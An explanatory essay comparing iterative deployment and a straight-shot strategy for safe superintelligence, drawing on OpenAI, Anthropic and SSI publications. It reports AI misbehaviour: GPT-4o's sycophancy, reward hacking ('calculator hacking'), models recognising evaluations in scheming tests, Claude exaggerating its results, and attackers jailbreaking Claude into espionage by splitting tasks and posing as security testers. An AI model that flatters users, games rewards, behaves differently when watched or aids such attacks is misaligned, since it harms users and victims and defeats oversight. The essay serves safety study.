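# Iterative deployment versus a straight shot to superintelligence as safety strategies

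## What the two strategies are and who holds them

Iterative deployment and the straight shot are two strategies for safely reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Under iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable AI systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Under a straight shot, a developer works directly towards superintelligence and releases no intermediate products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the fullest defence of iterative deployment. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, initially planned only a straight shot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, releases one model after another much as OpenAI does, but has published different reasons for doing so.

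All three companies want to avoid serious misuse by people and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. They disagree about where a developer can learn about such problems and how selling AI affects the people who build it.

### Degrees of release

The word "release" covers several different practices. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside its own organisation, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. In a restricted release, the developer gives only selected outside users access to the model or to its most dangerous capabilities. A general release opens the model to the public, usually through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other firms build software on a model that still runs on the developer's computers. An open-weight release goes furthest, because anyone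 can download the model's parameters and nobody can undo the release.

The further along this range a model goes, the more people can find its faults and the harder it is to withdraw. When OpenAI (2020) launched its first commercial product, an API for its GPT-3 model, it said one reason for not publishing the weights was that it could cut off harmful users of an API, but not users who had downloaded the model. Four years later, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) gave the example of state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, whom it had found and disrupted with Microsoft. OpenAI could not have cut off their access if they had been running the models on their own hardware. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, concludes that a developer who keeps this kind of control can responsibly deploy more aggressively than one who gives it up.

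Other approaches fall between the two strategies. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed, without the model itself. The company broadened its use of the term further in July 2026, when *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited, monitored use of a model by OpenAI's own staff and presented the lessons as a vindication of iterative deployment. If internal use counts, a laboratory pursuing a straight shot can also practise a good deal of iterative deployment, and the strategies differ only in what outside users and the wider public add.

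Both sides plan to release AI to the public eventually. SSI describes safe superintelligence as its product. OpenAI tests models before it releases them, and held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training to work on its safety. The dispute is therefore about what to release first and when. An iterative developer wants the public to use many weaker systems before a very strong one. If a straight shot goes to plan, the first system that outsiders use is already superintelligent, and it still has any flaws the developer missed in the laboratory.

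### GPT-2 and the beginnings of OpenAI's doctrine

OpenAI's practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), seven researchers announced the model but released only a much smaller version, because they feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The seven included Sutskever; Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic; and Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's policy research. Some of them came to hold rather different views from one another on release.

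In May 2019 the company called its procedure "staged release" and described it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. It planned to pause after each stage so that people could study the model, discuss what it meant for society and look for harm. The company had released the smallest version, with roughly 120 million parameters, in February. In May it released a version about three times as large and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security research.

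In the August stage of the release, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and reported its partners' findings in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people articles that GPT-2 wrote with some human selection, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months but warned that a partner's finding, or misuse of the August version, might change its mind.

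OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the sequence of releases nine months after it began. By then the Cornell group had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' output on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI counted the small increase from the August version to the full model in favour of release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

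This was a fairly easy test of the method. Very little went wrong, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped if a stage had gone badly. The company also couldn't hold the capability back for long. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class at around $20. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks.

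With GPT-3, in 2020, revenue became one of OpenAI's reasons for deployment. OpenAI said that commercial products would help fund its research, including safety work, and that selling access would show it what difficulties arise when people use AI systems in earnest. It began with a private beta and reviewed each proposed application before it went live. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Brundage and seven colleagues judged that deployment had taught them far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. They had prepared for political disinformation, but the misuse they encountered included spam promoting dubious medical products. They added in a footnote that they did not mean to recommend their approach to every developer or for every possible AI system.

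### The doctrine in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI extended a set of practices for language models into a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the company should deploy successively more powerful systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. It gave two reasons. The first was that a developer learns to operate powerful systems by operating weaker ones. The second was that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy, put regulation in place, and work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low.

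OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published in April, gives the premise of the argument for iterative deployment: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company wrote that even after extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It would therefore release new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a steadily broadening group, and improve them as it learned. At the end of the year, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, told a US Senate forum that iterative deployment had driven much of the company's understanding (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023).

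These texts do not commit OpenAI to releasing everything. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that deployment can empower malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, and accelerate an unsafe race. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but it did not say what evidence would show such a shift. The company's 2024 comment gave a more specific condition, based on the Preparedness Framework at the time. OpenAI would not deploy a model that it rated "High" or "Critical" for catastrophic risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium".

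### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

OpenAI's 2025 text, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives a theoretical basis for iterative deployment. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a discontinuous world, a developer can learn little directly from the systems before the jump, because they are too unlike the one after it. It can only rehearse by treating a weak model as though it were dangerous. OpenAI now expected a continuous world, in which the first AGI is one point along a series of ever more useful systems. Each model resembles the next, so what a developer learns from the current one carries over, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI wrote that iterative deployment aims to improve the understanding of safety and misuse, give society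 time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands.

The argument holds only if models' usefulness improves smoothly and the ways they fail change slowly enough for this year's remedies to work on next year's model. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, warning elsewhere in the same text that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are useful but not definitive. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys often and changes little each time. He added that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors. A later section examines whether progress is continuous.

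The text's account of OpenAI's history drew the sharpest objection. OpenAI cited its caution over GPT-2 as an example of discontinuous thinking. Brundage, who had left the company, replied that the release of GPT-2 "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was more worried about the purpose the retelling might serve. Nolan reports that he saw a burden of proof forming in which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists and a company keeps shipping until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

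The documents mostly support Brundage's account of the history. In its 2019 posts, OpenAI justified the delay by the risk of misuse, the likelihood that others would copy the model, and the need for time to study it. A sudden arrival of AGI was not among its reasons. Only a year before the dispute, OpenAI's own account of how it learned to release models began with GPT-2, and explained that the absence of significant misuse in the early stages gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. There is also some support for the other side. The OpenAI researchers of 2019 called their decision an experiment, were unsure that it was right for GPT-2, and hoped that it would help the field prepare for harder cases. This is much like the rehearsal described in the 2025 text, but a rehearsal can prepare for a gradual future as well as a sudden one.

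OpenAI seems to have softened the passage at some point. thezvi quotes a version in which the old view led to caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current version on OpenAI's page, "outsized caution" is a source of safety lessons, and OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model. thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if a developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. On that view, GPT-2 was a success even though the feared harm never came, because OpenAI tested whether the model was harmless while it could still withhold it.

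### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic could justify building and releasing frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, by claiming that safety research needs such models, that revenue from them pays for the research, or that releasing them helps society adapt. People often attribute all three claims to Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems cannot work on them. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself against a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic acknowledged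 that such research may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

All of this is an argument for building frontier models, and a straight-shot laboratory could accept all of it. Anthropic's conduct shows that a laboratory can build a model without releasing it right away. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic explained that it began to deploy Claude once the model was less far ahead of what was publicly available.

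The argument from revenue has much weaker support in the text. *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* does not appeal to income in its case for working at the frontier, although it does remark that alignment techniques are often economically valuable. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the essay reasoned that frontier models are very expensive to train, so some releases and deals with large technology firms seem necessary to fund them. The same reader feared that the result was an accelerating race between Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning about money is plausible, and OpenAI said the same of itself in 2020, but for Anthropic it remains an inference.

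*Core views* also does not present release as a way to help society adapt. It treats the disruption that rapid progress may bring as a danger, and Anthropic expects to use research findings for any warning it gives the world. Anthropic's later statements are mostly about the conditions of release. Its *Voluntary commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which requires stronger security and deployment safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as the areas in which the company must prepare, and the safeguards are to cover internal use as well as its products. These documents explain how Anthropic means to release models safely, but they are not evidence that it regards release as a source of safety in OpenAI's sense.

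### SSI's founding statement

In a statement of barely two hundred words, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) called itself the world's first straight-shot laboratory for safe superintelligence, with "one goal and one product". It said it would treat safety and capabilities together, as technical problems to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Its single focus would keep it from being distracted by management overhead and product cycles, and its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. This would let the company "scale in peace", the founders wrote. The founders were Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

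Sutskever was blunter in a Bloomberg interview quoted in GZERO Media's *What is safe superintelligence*, saying that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. He said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the usual name for content moderation at internet companies. This partly explains why the lessons of public release counted for little in the plan, since much of what OpenAI reported learning from GPT-3's users, such as the medical spam, belongs under trust and safety.

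The statement does not describe the business model on which the promised insulation depends, and Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how the founders would pay their bills and earn their investors a return. It also does not explain how a laboratory without outside users would know that its safety work was still ahead of its capabilities, which is where OpenAI had said that laboratories fall short. Sutskever qualified the plan in November 2025, partly with continual learning in mind, meaning a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after it is deployed.

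### The causal claims at issue

The two strategies rest on four claims about cause and effect, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The claim about feedback depends on failures being recoverable, meaning that people can notice, stop and repair the harm before it becomes permanent. The claim about social adaptation depends on time. Its supporters fear a capability overhang, in which capability that developers could have built or used earlier arrives all at once, and they value the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. SSI's plan relies on the other two claims, about commerce and racing, which concern the developers more than the models. OpenAI also listed an unsafe race among the possible downsides of its own deployments.

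| Claim | Strategy it favours | How it is supposed to work | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on failures | Iterative deployment | Users expose failures that pre-deployment evaluations (tests before a model goes into use) miss; the developer repairs them and builds the next model better | The first serious failure is not recoverable, or the next model fails in ways that the last one did not |
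| Social adaptation | Iterative deployment | People and institutions see and use weaker systems, and adjust their habits, defences and laws before stronger ones arrive | New models arrive faster than institutions can change, or harm spreads before defences do |
| Commercial distraction | Straight shot | Products take staff, computing power and attention away from safety work, and create deadlines that cut testing short | Revenue pays for safety work that would not otherwise happen, or investors press just as hard on a company with no products |
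| Race pressure | Straight shot | Public releases show rivals what is possible and attract money; rivals hurry and take less care | Rivals would hurry anyway, or a secretive laboratory alarms them just as much |

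## How public use exposes failures that tests miss

A developer chooses its own tests, so before release it mostly finds the failures it has thought to look for. Users use the system for purposes and in circumstances that the developer did not plan for, and there are far more users than testers.

### The feedback loop

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a small failure of this kind. A ChatGPT user asked for an Excel macro that would delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant, and its macro deleted whole rows without keeping a backup. The user ran it, lost their data and complained in the same conversation. Hannah Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, used other AI models to review past conversations, and one of these "judges" traced the loss to ChatGPT's assumption about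 what to delete.

This covers release, observation and diagnosis, the first three steps of the loop, in which any step can go wrong. To complete the loop, OpenAI would have to fix the behaviour (perhaps by training the model to ask before it deletes anything), write an evaluation that checks for the fault, and confirm that the next model passes.

A developer learns from a release only about the people who get the model and what they happen to do with it. The harm also happens before the developer learns of it. The Excel user's rows were gone before OpenAI knew about the problem, which is tolerable for a spreadsheet but not for the irreversible failures discussed in a later section.

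Observation fails when users don't notice a fault or the developer can't see how the model is being used. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a large OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files from its main part. It also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The excluded data probably contains much of the serious work that firms give to models.

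Failures are hard to diagnose because users' complaints describe symptoms, and a model update usually combines many changes. A developer may suppress the symptom in known cases without fixing the cause. Tests built from past failures may miss slightly different ones, although they do seem to help. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, based on its own staff's use of a model, that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

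Even a failure that the developer knows about and measures can return in the next model. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI began to track the behaviour. Williams and colleagues found 11 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2, but 35 per 100,000 from its successor, GPT-5.4.

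### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails badly once in every million conversations. If conversations are independent, the probability of seeing the failure at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is one in a million. A developer who ran 100,000 test conversations would have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. In 100 million real conversations, the failure would occur about 100 times.

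The comparison treats test conversations as a random sample of what users will do. Testers can do much better than random sampling if they guess what triggers a failure. If one in a hundred conversations on a particular subject goes wrong, 300 tests on that subject have a 95% chance of revealing the failure. So the advantage of real use is that it can expose failures whose triggers nobody guessed.

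A developer also learns little from the 100 failures unless somebody recognises them. The table shows what happens when users notice and report only a share of them. The shares are illustrative, since the true share must vary a great deal between kinds of failure.

| Share of failures that users report | Expected reports in 100 million conversations | Probability of at least one report | Average number of failures up to the first report |
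|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |

If users report one failure in a thousand, 100 million conversations reveal the failure no more reliably than 100,000 tests in which a careful reader checks every answer. The chance of finding a failure depends on the number of conversations multiplied by the share of failures that someone recognises. Unlike testing, public use also exposes users to the failure. At that reporting rate, about a thousand users suffer it by the time of the first report, and the developer still has to pick that report out from other complaints.

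A developer can raise the share by searching for failures itself, as Sheahan did. Her AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then considered whether ChatGPT had contributed. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users seemed unable to perceive some of the faults the judges found. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older o3, which was better than the still older o1, so observation may improve as models do. But a search that starts from worsening moods will tend to miss failures that please users.

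### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a fuller explanation on 2 May.

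OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. It scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

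The update did well on most of its tests. Results were generally good on the offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

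Before the launch, some of the expert testers who talk with each new OpenAI model said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update when the numbers were favourable. It launched the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

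The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let problems such as deception or personality block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to announce even small updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch.

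The loop worked well in one respect, since OpenAI found and reversed the failure within a few days of full release. The company also learned how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no fixed set of tests would have revealed. It had seen much less of this use a year earlier.

But sycophancy was common in the new model, so the arithmetic of rare failures does not explain this episode. Users in the A/B tests almost certainly encountered it, and OpenAI's measures recorded their reaction as satisfaction. A larger trial with the same measures might only have made the company more confident. Some of its own testers came closer to spotting the problem than the users did. A laboratory with no public users could also have caught it, if it had tested for sycophancy or trusted its testers. The ratings that probably made the sycophancy worse had also come from deployment.

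OpenAI's later measurements show that the lesson was incomplete. By 2026 the company was tracking emotional reliance as one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found 12.6 cases of it per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 32.1 in GPT-5.4.

### Misuse found through real use

People who misuse a model don't report it, so the developer has to watch for them. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

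The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A pre-deployment evaluation that checks whether a model refuses individual harmful requests would probably have missed this. Anthropic noticed the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. It then improved the classifiers that screen for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

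Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, might have thought of both tricks, but they could not have shown that a well-resourced group would use the tricks against real targets, or how far it would get. Anthropic also learned that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. But outsiders suffered the break-ins, and the company could see only what people did with Claude.

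Developers also have to find and fix failures faster than attackers learn. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. Yet Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Freely available software now reproduces much of what the campaign did. One espionage group had its own feedback loop, in which AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools and modified them until they escaped detection. Anthropic's fixes could protect its own service, but could not stop people from using the same methods with other models.

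### Evaluation awareness

Real use has another advantage over tests because models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This advantage grows as models become more capable. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and adding more recognisable tests would not solve the problem.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

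The other two measures came from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers used tests that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research introduced in September 2025 to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of these tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It engaged in "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how people oversee it, in 62% of the tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

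A model may recognise a test without behaving differently during it. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified almost every transcript from AIME, a mathematics competition, but the researchers found no case in which the model taking the test reasoned about an alignment evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a replication on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. This is evidence that the models represent the difference internally, but it does not show that they act on it.

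Still, there are signs that models' awareness of being tested does affect results. Researchers at OpenAI write that it has already influenced behavioural alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable. Testers can at least check how recognisable their own tests are by using *EvalDetectBench*, an open benchmark from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026).

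This is a serious problem for the straight shot, because a laboratory without outside users must rely much more on tests and on what its staff see. Public use helps because the model gets ordinary requests from people who want the work done. But a model that can recognise a test might also learn to recognise when a developer is monitoring real conversations, and a fault it hides well in public use would be as hard to see there as in the laboratory.

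### Evaluations built from real conversations

Since late 2025, OpenAI researchers have been developing tests that are harder for models to recognise as tests because they consist of real conversations. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, starts with conversations between users and an older model. The researchers remove information that could identify the user, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated auditors search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders measure the rates of familiar kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations to check the forecasts.

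In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. The researchers compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7.

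The method did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers had predicted that the method would beat this baseline, but on average across 20 categories it did not. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favoured the baseline, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. Its most notable miss was calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

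OpenAI wrote in its summary that it registered its GPT-5.4 predictions in advance. According to the paper, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, improved the method afterwards, and registered new forecasts in April before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the data for the rival forecasts, which made the simulation look somewhat worse. The corrections seem honest, and the forecasts are still a useful test of the method, but not all of the forecasts were available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

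Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce. Tools make this hard because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and it would be reckless to let an untested model run them on live systems. The researchers therefore had another model invent plausible results, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. They then asked GPT-5.4 to tell the real transcripts from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, GPT-5.4 made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

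This method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch a new kind if it appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. To be confident of seeing it that often, they needed it to occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. A one-in-a-million failure is far too rare to meet either threshold. In the period they studied, they knew of only one significant new misalignment in ChatGPT, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and their audit would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but it is a single case of a fairly common fault, and they established it in hindsight.

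Deployment simulation lets a developer with plenty of recent conversations learn before the next release some of what it would otherwise have learned afterwards. A developer that has never released anything has no such conversations of its own, but public collections could partly fill the gap. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider them as a resource for outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time.

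SSI could also test a superintelligence on such a collection, but the questions would be ones people had asked GPT-4. Williams and colleagues warn that even their results, which come from closely related models, provide little evidence about a sudden change in what models can do.

### What users select for

The loop mostly corrects failures that users complain about. Users may not complain about a failure that pleases them, and someone harmed outside the conversation can't. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message that asked another person for a gift card, a familiar pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the user's messages sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI decided to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users later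 regret, but the measure is still user satisfaction. A company that earns money from engagement has a further motive to train for approval, which a later section examines.

A developer can also train a model on user approval without meaning to. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov et al., 2025) points out that people tend to publish a model's output when it is correct or useful to them. Developers then collect text from the web to train the next model, which in effect learns partly from answers that users approved. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included such answers from GPT-3.

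The researchers tested the idea on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. They gave it 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a warehouse. A program took the place of users and kept only the correct solutions, choosing the shortest when a task had several. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then repeated the process. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block-stacking and Sokoban tasks as the original, and five times as many rover tasks. It also found longer plans than the original had.

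Most of the improvement came from selection. In one comparison on the block puzzles, the original model solved 52 tasks on average. The fifth generation solved 154 with selection and only 79 without it, even though the version without selection had trained on about eleven times as much material.

Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this process is a special case of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The core of the proof is short. Give each of the model's *N* answers a reward *R* of 1 if users keep it and 0 if they do not. REINFORCE then changes the model's parameters in the direction

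(1/*N*) Σ *R* ∇log π(*y*|*x*),

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and ∇log π(*y*|*x*) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Rejected answers have a reward of 0 and drop out of the sum. Ordinary fine-tuning on the *N*₊ answers that users kept follows the same sum, divided by *N*₊ instead of *N*. The two updates differ in size by a factor of *N*₊/*N*, but they point in the same direction. A second proof extends the result to answers left over from earlier models, with suitable weights.

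So a developer that trains on selected outputs is doing reinforcement learning with a reward that it never wrote down. Corrêa and colleagues fear that this hidden reward could conflict with safety training, and that biases in what people select could build up over generations of models. In the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had added the thumbs-up signal deliberately and could remove it. Finding out what millions of people had rewarded by choosing what to post would be much harder, and removing it from the training data would be harder still.

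The experiment does not show that this has damaged any model's safety. It measured planning ability, not honesty or obedience, and the program that stood in for users judged correctness perfectly, which real users do not. Web text is also only part of what a modern model is trained on, and later safety training may outweigh its influence. But the proof does not require users to choose well, so if they tend to keep answers that flatter them, it implies that the next generation of models will be more likely to flatter.

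Developers can limit the problem by judging models against standards that don't depend on approval, as Sheahan's judges did when they checked conversations against the Model Spec. A straight-shot laboratory would have no public thumbs-up ratings to mislead it. But it would still be partly exposed to the hidden reward if it trained on recent web text, which includes answers that users of other companies' models liked enough to publish.

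## What internal use can teach, and the harm it can do

A laboratory without customers can still learn from people who use its models. Its staff can work with the models, and it can pay testers to look for faults, lend a model to a few outside organisations, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. A straight-shot laboratory would need these sources to replace everything that OpenAI and Anthropic learn from the public. It would also need its unfinished models not to seriously harm outsiders, which is hard to take for granted after the events of July 2026.

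### Four substitutes for public use

| Source | Volume | Variety of users | Adversarial pressure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Potentially large, if staff run many models at once | Narrow: mostly researchers and engineers | Low, since staff want the model to work | None |
| Paid testers | Small | As wide as the laboratory chooses | High, if it hires them to attack the model | Low: the laboratory sets the task and receives the results |
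| Restricted release | Moderate | Wider, but only organisations that the laboratory trusts | Fairly low, because vetting keeps out most attackers | Moderate: customers can complain or leave |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Small, though they can search the laboratory's own records | Narrow: specialists in AI safety | High | Depends on who chooses them and who controls publication |

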